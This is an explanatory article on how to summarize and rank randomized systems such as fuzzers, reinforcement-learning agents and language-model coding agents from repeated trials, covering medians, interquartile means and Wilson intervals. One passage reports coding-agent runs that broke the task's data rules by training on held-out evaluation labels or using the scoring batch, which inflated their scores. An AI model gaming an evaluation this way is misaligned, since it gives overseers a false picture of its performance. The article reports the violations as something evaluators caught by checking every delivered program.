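# Ranking randomized systems from repeated trials: medians, scores relative to the best result, and time to first success

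## Trials, tasks and what a ranking claims

Many computer programs make random choices, so their results differ from run to run. An optimizer, which searches for the lowest value of a function, may start from a random point. Neural network training starts from random weights. A reinforcement-learning agent learns partly by trying random actions, and an AI agent built on a language model picks each word of its output by a weighted random draw. To find out which of several such programs is best, evaluators run each one many times on many test problems and combine the results into a ranking. There is more than one way to combine them, so two evaluators can produce different rankings from the same results.

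An *entrant* is one of the systems being compared. A *task* is one problem in the benchmark suite, the set of problems every entrant should attempt. A *trial* is one independent run of one entrant on one task, and the *budget* is the time or number of steps after which the evaluator stops the run. The notation x(a, t, r) stands for the result of entrant a on task t in trial r. The result may be a count of bugs, an error rate, a time, or 1 for success and 0 for failure. Eleven entrants on 22 tasks with 20 trials each give 4,840 results. The trial number r is only a label, so the third trial on one task has no connection with the third trial on another unless each run covers the whole suite.

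The word *seed* has two meanings here. A random seed is the starting value of a pseudo-random number generator, the routine that produces a program's random-looking numbers. A seed file is an input that a fuzzer starts from.

Many of the examples that follow come from fuzzing, a way of testing software. A fuzzer looks for bugs by feeding large numbers of generated inputs to another program, the target. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual loop. The fuzzer picks a seed file, changes it at random, runs the target on the changed file and records what happens. If the target does something new, the fuzzer keeps the changed file for further changes. The loop repeats until the budget runs out, often after 24 hours. The main goal is to find an input that crashes the target. Many fuzzers guide their search by coverage, the amount of the target's code that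 their inputs have run. Researchers also score fuzzers by coverage, since bugs are rare and a fuzzer cannot find a bug in code it never runs.

### Two reductions

Turning x(a, t, r) into a ranking takes two steps. The evaluator first reduces each entrant's trials on a task to a single number, which serves as its score on that task. The evaluator then combines these scores across tasks, and must decide how to weigh a win on one task against a loss on another. Some invented results for two entrants, where higher is better, show how much the ranking depends on each step.

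| Task | A's trials | B's trials | Median, A and B | Best trial, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48, 50, 52 | 20, 45, 100 | 50 and 45 | 52 and 100 |
| 2 | 19, 20, 21 | 17, 18, 19 | 20 and 18 | 21 and 19 |
| 3 | 28, 30, 32 | 85, 90, 95 | 30 and 90 | 32 and 95 |

A has the higher median, the middle value of the trials, on tasks 1 and 2. It therefore comes first by average rank, the mean of an entrant's places across tasks, with 1.33 against B's 1.67. If the evaluator uses each entrant's best trial instead, B leads on tasks 1 and 3 and comes first. B also comes first if the evaluator averages the medians directly, with 51 against A's 33.3, because its large lead on task 3 outweighs its narrow losses on tasks 1 and 2.

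Published benchmarks involve both choices, though not always explicitly. *In Bugs We Trust?* (Madadi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) states both for two suites of fuzzing tasks, Google's FuzzBench and Magma: fuzzers are ranked on each task by their mean over trials, then ordered by their average rank across tasks.

### A typical run, the best run and a reliable one

Hicks (2020), in *Fuzzing and how to evaluate it*, uses two loaded dice to illustrate reducing repeated trials to a single number. Die A rolls 6, 6, 1, 1, 6 and die B rolls 4 five times. A has the higher median, 6 against 4, but both have a mean of 4. A also has both the highest and lowest rolls, so which die is better depends on what the rolls are for.

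The same goes for AI agents. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested agents on 500 tasks that each involve fixing a fault in real software. The study combined three language models with two scaffolds (the software that lets a model use tools) and two settings of the model's randomness, and ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on every task. One agent solved an average of 34.4% of tasks in a single attempt. Given five attempts at each task, it would solve 52.9% of them at least once and only 15.5% all five times.

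Agents with equal averages can differ far more than this. Suppose one agent always solves the same third of the tasks and never the rest, while another has a one-in-three chance on every task. Both average 33% on a single attempt. With five attempts per task, the first still solves 33% of the tasks at least once, while the second solves about 87%. If all five attempts must succeed, the first still scores 33% and the second scores 0.4%. Someone who can easily check answers and try again should prefer the second agent. The first has an advantage for someone who runs the same tasks every day, unattended and with one attempt at each, and that person has good reason to prefer it.

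Fuzzers, too, can be ranked by what they find at least once or by how reliably they find it. *FirmReBugger* (2026), a benchmark for fuzzers that test the software inside devices, reports both. It counts the bugs a fuzzer triggers at least once in ten trials, and it measures consistency as the share of trials in which the fuzzer triggers a bug, averaged over all bugs. Only one fuzzer triggered a particular bug, and it did so in one trial of ten. That bug adds 1 to the fuzzer's count but only 0.1 to the sum used to calculate its consistency. The two leading fuzzers, Hoedur and MultiFuzz, triggered 150 and 144 bugs, and Hoedur was also more consistent, so the two measures rank this pair the same way. Such measures can also disagree. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on office software, two models had the same best score of 0.80 on one task in three runs each, but one of them could not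 repeat it. Three runs on one task are thin evidence about either model, but they are enough to show that equal best scores can hide a difference in consistency.

### These tasks, or tasks like them

Repeated trials let an evaluator say that A did better than B on these tasks, but readers usually want to know whether A will do better on their own. More trials make the claim about these tasks firmer but do little for the wider claim, which depends on the number and choice of tasks. When Klees and colleagues compared the fuzzer AFL with its variant AFLFast, AFLFast generally did better on three tools for handling compiled programs but had no statistically significant advantage on two image and video programs. If they had tested only the first three, readers could have wrongly concluded that AFLFast was better for fuzzing in general.

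Madadi and colleagues measured how much a ranking depends on the choice of tasks. They split 16 FuzzBench tasks at random into two halves, ranked nine fuzzers on each half and measured how well the two rankings agreed, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Over up to 10,000 such splits, agreement averaged 0.84 when they ranked by coverage and 0.37 when they ranked by bugs. Half a suite gives a less reliable ranking than a whole one, and the standard correction for length, 2γ/(1 + γ) for an agreement of γ, raises the figures to about 0.91 and 0.54. The bug ranking is still unreliable after this correction. Coverage on one half predicted the bug ranking on the other half better (0.63) than bugs did. This supports using coverage as a stand-in for bugs on FuzzBench, but on Magma its advantage nearly disappeared (0.61 against 0.60).

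Even high agreement between halves supports the ranking only for tasks from the same pool. The researchers who assembled these 16 tasks favoured programs with many known bugs, and kept only those in which at least 30% of the fuzzers found a bug. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues more generally that, under suitable assumptions about how the test data arose, statistics can justify extending a score to the problem the data represent, but a claim of progress on, say, image classification as a whole needs further argument.

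### What a fixed seed does not fix

Some evaluators try to remove the randomness by fixing the random seed instead of averaging over trials. The generator then produces the same sequence of numbers in every trial, but the time each step takes can still vary, as can the behaviour of the target and the machine. A shared seed also doesn't give two entrants the same luck, because they use the numbers for different decisions. Even when a fixed seed makes a run repeatable, the result is still only one sample from the range of results that different seeds would give.

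*The unbearable randomness of fuzzing* (Zhang, Malmain and colleagues, 2026), a study from the French engineering school Eurecom, examines how much variation remains. The researchers ran the fuzzer AFL++ for 23 hours per trial and counted the inputs it processed. They chose this measure because it reacts to small disturbances, whereas coverage levels off late in a run. They measured spread with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean.

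They began with an empty target and a fixed seed, so that only the machine could cause differences. On their own server, 100 trials ranged from 536 to 587 million executions, with a coefficient of variation of 1.8%. On Google's cloud, the coefficient was 3.6% across 65 completed trials. They then tested 20 real programs on the cloud. AFL++ rated ten of them 100% stable, which should mean that the same input always takes the same path through the code. They ran 80 to 102 trials of each program with a fixed seed and a scheduler that takes inputs strictly in turn, and 50 to 68 trials with the default settings.

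| Target | Fixed seed: range in millions | Fixed seed: variation | Default: range in millions | Default: variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lcms (rated stable) | 4 to 195 | 44.9% | 16 to 379 | 36.8% |
| zlib (rated stable) | 267 to 1,655 | 37.2% | 990 to 2,022 | 15.5% |
| bloaty (rated stable) | 68 to 125 | 12.6% | 45 to 132 | 27.1% |
| openssl (rated stable) | 965 to 1,129 | 2.9% | 1,048 to 1,319 | 4.6% |
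| sqlite3 (rated unstable) | 47 to 640 | 106.8% | 77 to 1,606 | 130.3% |

Even with the seed fixed, the fastest trial on lcms, a target rated perfectly stable, ran nearly fifty times as many inputs as the slowest. Fixing the seed narrowed the spread on some targets and widened it on others, and Zhang and colleagues found no statistically reliable difference in variation between the settings. With only ten programs in each group, that comparison could have missed a modest effect. They also changed the scheduler along with the seed, so the experiment cannot isolate the seed's effect. Neither weakness affects the main result, because the fixed-seed trials alone establish it.

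Trials diverge because a fuzzer uses what it has just observed to choose what to keep and what to try next, so a tiny early difference changes everything that follows. For bloaty, the team traced the divergence to a single system call that occasionally failed. The failure didn't change the target's output, but it slightly changed the target's internal path, so the fuzzer kept an input in some trials that it discarded in others. The lists of test inputs differed after a few seconds. AFL++ did not detect the instability because it measures stability only on the inputs it saves.

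Coverage varies less, mostly by under 10%, but that was enough to change the rankings. The team compared nine FuzzBench experiments from spring 2021, all with the same versions of 11 fuzzers and the same 22 targets, and each planned with 20 trials. The order of the fuzzers by median coverage stayed the same in all nine experiments on only one target. On another target, a fuzzer that came second in one experiment came ninth in a repeat. Some reversals occur between fuzzers that perform almost equally, because a ranking still has to put one of them first. On the target curl, Honggfuzz beat AFL++ on 25 May and lost to it on 29 May, but their mean coverage over all the experiments was 17,965 and 17,960 respectively. Bug counts can vary much more. In *Robustness-Aware Evaluation and Enhancement of Mutation-Based Fuzzing for Bug Discovery* (2026), the number of distinct bugs found per trial ranged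 from 1 to 13 across 20 trials of AFL++ on the PDF library poppler.

Setting a language model's temperature to 0 resembles fixing a random seed, because the model should then always choose the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word). Bjarnason and colleagues found no less variation at temperature 0 than at the usual settings, because rounding and the way servers batch requests still shift the probabilities. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, the text was identical for 93 tokens and differed at the 94th; one run solved the task and the other failed. One agent's average score also fell from 31.4% to 20.4% when they set the temperature to 0, so a score from that setting would describe a weaker agent than the one people use. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) identifies further sources of variation outside the model, including ambiguous instructions, retry rules and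 timeouts.

### Repeated trials in published work

Researchers have long known that identical runs can give different results, and *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) traces this lesson from deep reinforcement learning to coding agents. Fuzzing researchers were slow to act on it. Klees and colleagues surveyed 32 fuzzing papers from 2012 to 2018 and found that 17 never mentioned the number of trials. The surveyors assumed that these papers ran only one. Of the 15 papers with several trials, 12 gave no measure of variation.

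To see whether this mattered, they ran AFL and AFLFast themselves, generally with at least 30 trials of 24 hours for each combination of fuzzer, target and seed files. On nm, a tool that lists the symbols in a compiled program, the median number of crashing inputs found was 448 for AFL and 1,239 for AFLFast. But one AFL trial found just over 1,200 and one AFLFast trial found around 800, so anyone who saw only those two would have ranked AFL higher.

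Those trials started from an empty seed file. When they started from a small valid file instead, the medians on nm fell to 23 and 24, and the difference between the fuzzers disappeared. With three sampled files as seeds, AFLFast led by 4 crashes to 0 after 6 hours, but AFL led by 14 to 8 after 24 hours. Both differences were statistically significant. The task t in x(a, t, r) must therefore include the seed files and the time budget as well as the target program.

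Six years later, *SoK* (Schloegel, Bars and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 150 fuzzing papers from 2018 to 2023, chosen at random from 289 at leading conferences. Only 21 of them, or 14%, gave no number of trials, against 53% in the earlier survey. The Mann-Whitney test, which checks whether one entrant's results tend to be higher than another's, appeared in 37% of the papers; by Hicks's count, none of the 32 papers in the earlier survey had run any statistical test. The two surveys chose their papers differently, so the percentages are only roughly comparable, but repeating trials had clearly become normal. Most papers still did not analyze the repeats carefully: 63% ran no statistical test and 73% gave no measure of uncertainty. In addition, 55% used fewer than ten trials in at least one experiment. A small number of trials can sometimes be enough. *Evaluating Feedback-Driven Black-Box Processes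 via Stochastic Modeling and Simulation* (2026) reports that cutting trials from 20 to 5 left the relative differences between fuzzers intact under its own metrics. The number needed depends on how far apart the entrants are and how widely their trials scatter.

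## The median over repeated trials

An evaluator who has run an entrant 20 times on a task needs one number to summarize the results, usually the mean or the median. The median is the middle result, or the value halfway between the two middle results when the number of trials is even. FuzzBench ranks fuzzers on each task by median coverage, while Madadi and colleagues used the mean in their study of the same suite.

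A *trimmed mean*, a compromise between the mean and the median, leaves out a fixed share of the results at each end and averages the rest. The *interquartile mean* (IQM) leaves out the lowest and highest quarters, so with 20 trials it averages the 6th to the 15th results. When the number of trials is not a multiple of four, evaluators handle the remainder differently. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) rounds down, so with nine trials it drops two results at each end and averages the other five. With three trials, this rule drops none, so the IQM equals the mean. *KernelGenBench* (2026), a benchmark for programs that language models write for graphics processors, gives partial weight to the results at the boundary. With three trials, its formula would give the middle result two-thirds of the weight.

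### Robustness and precision

One extreme result can move the mean of 20 trials by any amount. The interquartile mean (IQM) can tolerate five extreme results at one end and the median nine, because the IQM averages only the middle ten results and the median only the middle two. For the same reason, a median time can exist even when some trials never finish.

This protection reduces precision when the results are well behaved. For two textbook distributions, the table gives the number of trials each summary needs to match the precision of a mean over 100 trials. The figures hold when the number of trials is large.

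| Distribution of results | Mean | IQM | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (bell-shaped) | 100 | 120 | 157 |
| Laplace (sharper peak, longer tails) | 100 | 61 | 50 |

The median does badly in the first row and well in the second because, for a given number of trials, its precision depends only on how densely the results cluster around it. Its standard error, the typical size of its chance error, is about 1/(2f√n), where n is the number of trials and f is the density of results at the median. If few results fall near the median, f is small and the median is unreliable, even if many results cluster elsewhere.

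### An interval without assumptions about shape

The median has a confidence interval that works for any distribution, as long as the trials are independent. A new trial is equally likely to fall above or below an entrant's true median, so the number of trials below it behaves like the number of heads in n tosses of a fair coin. With 20 trials, the interval from the 6th to the 15th ordered result misses the true median only if at most 5 trials, or at least 15, fall below that median. Twenty coin tosses give a split this uneven 4.1% of the time, so the interval covers the true median about 96% of the time. In general, the interval from the j-th lowest to the j-th highest result has coverage 1 − 2·P(K ≤ j − 1), where K is the number of heads in n tosses.

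| Trials | Interval from | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | lowest to highest | 75% |
| 5 | lowest to highest | 94% |
| 6 | lowest to highest | 97% |
| 10 | 2nd to 9th | 98% |
| 20 | 6th to 15th | 96% |

Three trials can't give more than 75% coverage by this method, because all three results fall on the same side of the true median one time in four. Reaching 95% takes at least six trials, and with six the interval has to run from the worst result to the best.

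### When trials end in one of two places

Suppose every trial on a task ends at 1,000 if the entrant gets past some obstacle and at 100 if it doesn't. For example, a fuzzer might need to guess a file format's opening bytes before it can reach most of the program. The table gives the three summaries for different numbers of trials, out of 20, that get past the obstacle.

| Trials that break through | Median | IQM | Mean |
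|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 15 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 775 |
| 11 | 1,000 | 640 | 595 |
| 9 | 100 | 460 | 505 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 325 |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

An entrant that breaks through in 11 of 20 trials has a median of 1,000, while one that does so in 9 has a median of 100, though their means are 595 and 505. Chance alone often produces such a gap. If two entrants each have a 50% chance of breaking through in any trial, one will have a median of 1,000 and the other a median of 100 in about 34% of 20-trial comparisons. The median also misses large differences, since it is 1,000 both for an entrant that breaks through 11 times and for one that never fails. The IQM changes more gradually when about half the trials succeed, but it also ignores failures that make up a quarter of the trials or less.

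The confidence interval shows how uncertain the median is. When 6 to 14 trials break through, the 6th result is 100 and the 15th is 1,000, so the interval covers the whole range. An evaluator who sees such an interval should report the share of trials that broke through, since in this example that share fully describes the results.

Real results can come close to this pattern. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) trained the same language model eight times, changing only its starting weights and the order of the training data. Five runs ended with a perplexity between 19.0 and 19.7, and the other three ended at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. Lower perplexity means the model predicts text better. The median of the eight lies within the successful group, so it doesn't show that three runs failed. The mean is between 22.5 and 23, which is typical of neither the successful runs nor the failed ones. The paper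 lists all eight results, which is better than any summary for so few trials.

Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, trained a web agent to correct specific mistakes and repeated each training run. On held-out examples of a mistake on a job site, five trained versions made the right click at rates of 0.81, 0.24, 0.86, 0.00 and 0.76. For a mistake on a shop's form, the rates were 0.22, 1.00, 0.78, 0.78 and 0.78. The medians, 0.76 and 0.78, suggest that the two corrections work about equally well, but the means are 0.53 and 0.71. In another ten runs, about 40% of the results were near 0.09 and the rest near 0.80. The interquartile mean was 0.56, which falls between the two groups, with an interval from 0.19 to 0.81. A test for two peaks gave p = 0.07, which is suggestive but not conclusive evidence of a split.

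A small number of trials may also miss the lower peak. If an entrant fails 20% of the time, a set of three trials has a 51% chance of containing no failures, while a set of 20 has a 1% chance. *Below the Noise Floor* (2026) studied small models trained to imitate larger ones, with three to six runs per setting. In one three-run setting, a collapse to 0.9% appeared only in the last batch of runs. The paper presents its results as evidence that such collapses happen and makes no claim about how often.

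### A failure that the median leaves out

FuzzBench's *2024-05-22-bases report* (2024) includes a failure of this kind. Centipede, one of six fuzzers in the experiment, had 20 trials on libpcap, a library for capturing network traffic. Its lowest trial reached a coverage of only 101, while its median was 2,911.5 and its mean about 2,799.

That one trial accounts for the whole gap between the two summaries. The other 19 average 2,941. The standard deviation is 645 across all 20 trials but only about 116 across those 19, which is too small for a second trial to have collapsed. On this target, every trial of every fuzzer ended with coverage of either at most 101 or more than 2,400. All 21 trials of AFL and AFLFast were in the lower group, with coverage between 33 and 43. Centipede's bad trial therefore looks like a run that never got past the obstacle that stopped those two fuzzers, though the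 published figures don't establish the cause.

The choice of summary decides who comes first on libpcap and on at least two other targets.

| Target and fuzzer | Trials | Lowest | Median | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| libpcap, Centipede | 20 | 101 | 2,911.5 | 2,799.0 | 3,218 |
| libpcap, LibAFL | 4 | 2,631 | 2,844 | 2,807.3 | 2,910 |
| openthread, AFL++ | 11 | 3,048 | 3,587 | 3,410.5 | 3,682 |
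| openthread, LibAFL | 20 | 3,050 | 3,574 | 3,583.6 | 4,037 |
| freetype2, AFL++ | 11 | 10,459 | 11,558 | 11,471.1 | 12,013 |
| freetype2, LibAFL | 20 | 10,378 | 11,480 | 11,516.7 | 12,718 |

On all three benchmarks, LibAFL comes second by median and first by mean. The numbers of trials are uneven because the experiment was still running when FuzzBench produced the report. None of these rankings is secure. On libpcap, the 96% interval for Centipede's median runs from 2,851 to 3,007, which overlaps the range of LibAFL's four trials, 2,631 to 2,910. Even that full range has only 88% coverage as an interval for LibAFL's median.

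The differences on openthread are more substantial. Four of AFL++'s 11 trials ended between 3,048 and 3,115 and the other seven above 3,470, so its median falls in the upper group and doesn't reflect the lower one. The interval from its 3rd to its 9th result, which has 93% coverage, includes results from both groups. LibAFL has almost the same median, but at least five of its 20 trials passed 3,880, well above AFL++'s best. A user who can run several trials and combine what they find would have good reason to choose LibAFL, even though AFL++ ranks higher by median.

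### Extreme results that should not count

Ignoring extreme results is an advantage when those results don't measure the entrant fairly. *Identical Runs, Different Results* gives an example and shows in unusual detail how the results of one task spread. The researchers gave coding agents a working program that predicts whether a US flight will leave late, and asked them to improve it. They scored each improved program on a million flights that the agents never saw. The score, called AUC, is the chance that the program ranks a randomly chosen late flight above a randomly chosen punctual one. The researchers paired each of three agents with two language models and ran each pairing 52 times, for a total of 312 runs.

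Ten runs broke the task's data rules. Five trained on labelled data reserved for evaluation, and five computed features from the batch of flights they were supposed to score. The seven highest scores in the study all came from these ten runs. Without them, the best score falls from 0.8293 to 0.7695.

Five of the ten rule-breaking runs came from one pairing, the agent Hermes on the model GLM-5.3 Flash. Hermes averages 0.7427 over all 52 of its runs, ahead of the agent OpenCode on the same model at 0.7417. Over only the runs that kept the rules, Hermes averages 0.7379 and OpenCode 0.7400, so the rule-breaking runs reverse the order. They affect a median much less, because removing five results from the top of 52 moves the middle by only two or three places. But the median would not have revealed the violations, which the researchers found by checking every delivered program. An evaluator who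 relies on a robust summary instead of such a check will discard both Centipede's real failure and Hermes's invalid successes.

Among the runs that followed the rules, the results have no second peak large enough to move the mean far from the median. The two are within 0.0025 of each other in each pairing.

| Agent and model | Runs within the rules | Mean | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
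| pi, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 51 | 0.7456 | 0.7462 | 0.0125 |
| Hermes, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 49 | 0.7441 | 0.7437 | 0.0109 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 52 | 0.7403 | 0.7418 | 0.0096 |
| OpenCode, GLM-5.3 Flash | 51 | 0.7400 | 0.7402 | 0.0097 |
| Hermes, GLM-5.3 Flash | 47 | 0.7379 | 0.7404 | 0.0112 |
| pi, GLM-5.3 Flash | 52 | 0.7361 | 0.7359 | 0.0104 |

Only OpenCode and Hermes on GLM-5.3 Flash change places between the two columns, and their medians differ by just 0.0002. The choice of summary matters much less here than the number of runs. The six means span 0.0095, which is less than the typical standard deviation within a single pairing, 0.0107. If an evaluator compares the averages of three runs from each of two pairings on the same model, the weaker pairing comes out ahead in 28% to 44% of all possible draws. The researchers estimate that detecting the widest gap between two agents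 on one model, 0.0053, would take about 66 runs per agent when comparing means. Comparing medians would take about 100 if the results are roughly bell-shaped.

A user who only wants one good program would not need most of these runs. Keeping the best rule-abiding program out of three attempts raised the median score from 0.7412 to 0.7493, an increase nearly as large as the gap between the best and worst pairings. Further attempts helped mainly by making poor results less likely. Going from one to ten raised the 5th percentile of the kept program's score by 0.0240 and the 95th by only 0.0076.

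All these sizes come from one task and one year of data. On flights from the following year, the programs kept about a third of their improvement over the starting code. The pairings' means spanned 0.0021, still less than the typical standard deviation of 0.0060 among runs of the same pairing.

### The median of three runs

When each run either succeeds or fails, the median of three runs is the outcome that occurs at least twice. If an agent has a 30% chance of solving a task, the median is a success 22% of the time. At a 70% chance, it is a success 78% of the time. On average, then, the median of three understates an agent's success rate on tasks it usually fails and overstates it on tasks it usually solves.

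*Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes enough detail to show how using the median affects a ranking. In this benchmark, agents try to speed up 32 scientific programs. An agent's reward on a task is the share of running time it saves, or zero if its program gives wrong results or is no faster. In version 1.0, eight agents ran three times on every task. In the main results, an agent's score is its median reward on each task, averaged over the tasks. The paper also gives scores by round, where the first round contains the first run to finish on each task, the second round contains the second, and the third contains the last. Three agents were close together in fifth to seventh place.

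| Agent | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Mean of rounds | Median runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 19.23 | 20.07 | 22.84 | 20.72 | 19.08 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19.47 | 19.78 | 21.70 | 20.32 | 20.63 |
| GLM-5.2 | 19.29 | 19.92 | 14.22 | 17.81 | 19.92 |

Ranking by median runs instead of the mean of the rounds moves V4-Pro from sixth to fifth, GLM-5.2 from seventh to sixth, and V4-Flash from fifth to below both. It also swaps third and fourth place. Grok 4.6 leads GLM-5.3-Flash by the mean, 26.16 to 25.58, but trails it by median runs, 26.24 to 27.34.

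V4-Flash and the last-placed agent, Hy3, both score lower on their median runs than in any of the three rounds. This can happen when an agent succeeds on different tasks in different rounds. For example, an agent might attempt three tasks in each round and succeed on a different one each time, saving 60% of the running time on that task and nothing on the other two. It would score 20 in every round, but its median run on every task would score zero. Using medians probably helped GLM-5.2, whose third round was much weaker than the other two, because when a task goes badly only once, its median is one of the two better runs.

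Neither order of the three agents is reliable. V4-Flash leads V4-Pro by 0.4 points on the mean of the rounds, with a standard error of about 1.3. The ranking as a whole is steadier. Liu and colleagues compared rounds using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of agents and −1 when they disagree on every pair. It was between 0.79 and 0.86, so two or three of the 28 pairs changed order from one round to another. The first, second and last places were the same in every round. Much of this stability comes from averaging over 32 tasks. An agent's reward on a single task varied by 6.9 to 13.2 points between runs, but its average over all tasks varied by 0.6 to 3.9.

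Version 1.1 of the benchmark scores a single run per task. When two agents each ran the full benchmark three times, their scores had standard deviations of 2.5 and 4.4 points. Part of this variation is measurement error, since scores varied by about 1.5 points when the researchers rescored the same finished programs.

### The median over tasks

Evaluators also use the median to combine scores from different tasks. This was common in deep reinforcement learning, where researchers test agents on suites of Atari games. They rescale scores on each game so that random play scores 0 and an average human scores 1. Some agents score above 50 on a single game, which is enough to dominate the mean over the suite. Researchers therefore averaged each agent's trials on each game and reported the median of these averages across games.

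Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, objected that an agent could score zero on nearly half the tasks without changing this median. On a suite of 20 games, an agent that scores 1 on 11 games and 0 on the other nine has a median of 1, the same as an agent that scores 1 on all 20. The arithmetic is the same as in the two-peaked example, but the loss is more serious. Nine bad trials on one task may be bad luck, and a user may do better by trying again, but trying again won't help with nine games on which the agent averages zero over its trials, because it can't play them.

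Their other objections were statistical. They ran five published methods 100 times each on a suite of 26 games, then drew smaller samples of these runs to see how much the median varied. They found that the median needs 50 to 100 runs per game to stabilize, while most papers on this suite had used three or five. They also compared a method with a copy of itself whose scores they had raised, and needed 100 runs to detect a 10% increase using the median and 25 runs to detect a 25% increase.

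The median over tasks is also biased when there are few runs. Suppose an agent's true averages on three tasks are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9. Each run on the middle task scores 0 or 1 with equal chance, while scores on the other two never vary. The true median is 0.5, but with one run per task the observed median is 0.4 or 0.9, which averages 0.65. If the two constant scores were 0.1 and 0.6 instead, the observed median would average 0.35. The bias can therefore raise one entrant's score and lower another's in the same comparison. For one of the five methods, Agarwal and colleagues found that the expected median differed by 0.03 between 5 runs and 100, more than a third of the method's improvement over a rival.

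They proposed replacing the median with the interquartile mean (IQM), calculated over all runs on all tasks together. With 26 games and 10 runs each, there are 260 scores, and the IQM averages the middle 130. In the example of 20 games, it falls to 0.6 for the agent that fails on nine. It also varied much less than the median from one set of runs to another. They recommended reporting it with an interval and a curve showing the share of runs above each score. They did not consider it definitive, because the ranking of the methods they examined changed with the choice of summary.

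### How researchers use the interquartile mean now

Using the IQM has become normal practice in reinforcement learning. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026) teaches it and gives the original reasons, that outliers can dominate a mean and that a median ignores magnitudes. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (November 2026) leads its Atari results with the IQM because a few easy games, such as Breakout and Boxing, would inflate a mean. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) describes score aggregation as already well explored and adopts the IQM without revisiting the question. The IQM is less common in other fields. *KernelGenBench* defines both the median and the IQM but uses neither in its main tables, which report geometric means because its scores are ratios of running times.

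Experience has also exposed a weakness in the IQM. Because it pools the runs, it can drop exactly those in which a method failed. For example, if three tasks with three trials each give results of 1, 1, 1 on the first task and 1, 1, 0 on the other two, the IQM drops both failures, as the table shows.

| Summary | Value |
|---|---|
| Median over trials, on each task | 1, 1 and 1 |
| Median over tasks of the task means | 0.67 |
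| Median of all nine results together | 1 |
| IQM of all nine results together | 1 |
| Mean of all nine results | 0.78 |

Only the second and last rows reflect the failures, so the older median over tasks can be more sensitive to failed runs than the IQM that replaced it. In *SUN* (2026), a study of agents that explore their surroundings, one version of the method ranked second by IQM but fifth by median because it failed in some runs on the two hardest mazes. Those runs lowered its averages on the mazes, and therefore its median, but the IQM excluded them. A weak but consistent competing method did better by median than by IQM. Song, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *R2R2*, also warn that dropping the lowest quarter of scores hides failed runs, and the methods they compare differ more by mean than by IQM.

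These papers also use the word *median* for different quantities, so two papers can report different medians for identical results. *SACHI* (2026) takes the median over all tasks and runs together (the third row of the table), whereas Agarwal and colleagues criticized the median in the second row.

A reader who wants to know about failures needs a second number beside the IQM. *SACHI* and the *JumpStart* study both add the *optimality gap*, also proposed in 2021. This is the average amount by which runs fall short of a target score, usually 1, with runs above the target counted as zero. It trims nothing, so it is 0.22 in the nine-result example. A few enormous scores on easy games don't affect it, but the target must mean the same thing on every task. For trials on a single task, the lowest result or the share of failed trials serves the same purpose without a target.

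## Success or failure as the outcome of a trial

Many tasks have only two outcomes. A fuzzer triggers a particular bug within its budget or it doesn't, and an agent's repair passes the tests or fails them. The result x(a, t, r) is then 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the unknown probability p that entrant a succeeds in a trial on task t fully describes how the results vary. The evaluator estimates p by the *success rate*, s/n, where s is the number of successes in n trials.

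### The success rate and its interval

Introductory textbooks put a 95% interval of p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n) around a success rate p̂ estimated from n trials. This interval is unreliable when the rate is near 0 or 1. If every trial fails, it contains only 0, as if the evaluator had proved that the entrant can never succeed. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, warn against reading an estimated error of zero in this way.

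The Wilson interval avoids the problem by calculating the standard error from each candidate value of p instead of from the observed rate. It contains every p for which p̂ lies within z standard errors, √(p(1 − p)/n), of p. Its limits are

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The table gives the interval for several results from 20 trials, along with the median.

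| Successes in 20 trials | Success rate | 95% Wilson interval | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% to 16% | failure |
| 1 | 5% | 1% to 24% | failure |
| 9 | 45% | 26% to 66% | failure |
| 11 | 55% | 34% to 74% | success |
| 20 | 100% | 84% to 100% | success |

An entrant with success probability p fails 20 times in a row with probability (1 − p)^20, which falls to 5% when p is 13.9%. An entrant that fails all 20 trials could therefore still have a true success rate of up to about 14%, as a one-sided 95% bound. The limit in the table is higher mainly because a two-sided interval leaves only 2.5% at each end. When the number of trials n is larger, the one-sided bound is close to 3/n, so it takes about 300 straight failures to rule out a success rate of 1%.

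Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, used Wilson intervals to check part of their benchmark, Thinkingbox. It tests agents on 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or processing a refund, with a language model playing the customer. Automatic judges labelled the customer's replies as "supported" or "unsupported" by the available facts, and a human reviewer checked 60 replies with each label. The reviewer agreed with all 60 "supported" labels (interval 94.0% to 100%) but only 32 of the 60 "unsupported" labels (interval 40.9% to 65.4%). The textbook formula would have given the "supported" labels an interval of zero width at 100%.

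The last column of the table shows why the median is a poor summary here. The median of yes-or-no results is a majority vote, so it is the same for 11 successes as for 20, although their Wilson intervals don't overlap, and different for 9 and 11, whose intervals are mostly the same. More trials don't fix this. If an agent has a 70% chance of success, the chance that the median is a success rises from 78% with three trials to 97% with 21, so the median approaches 1 instead of 0.7. The mean of the same results is the success rate, and outliers can't distort it because every result is 0 or 1.

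### At least one success, or nothing but successes

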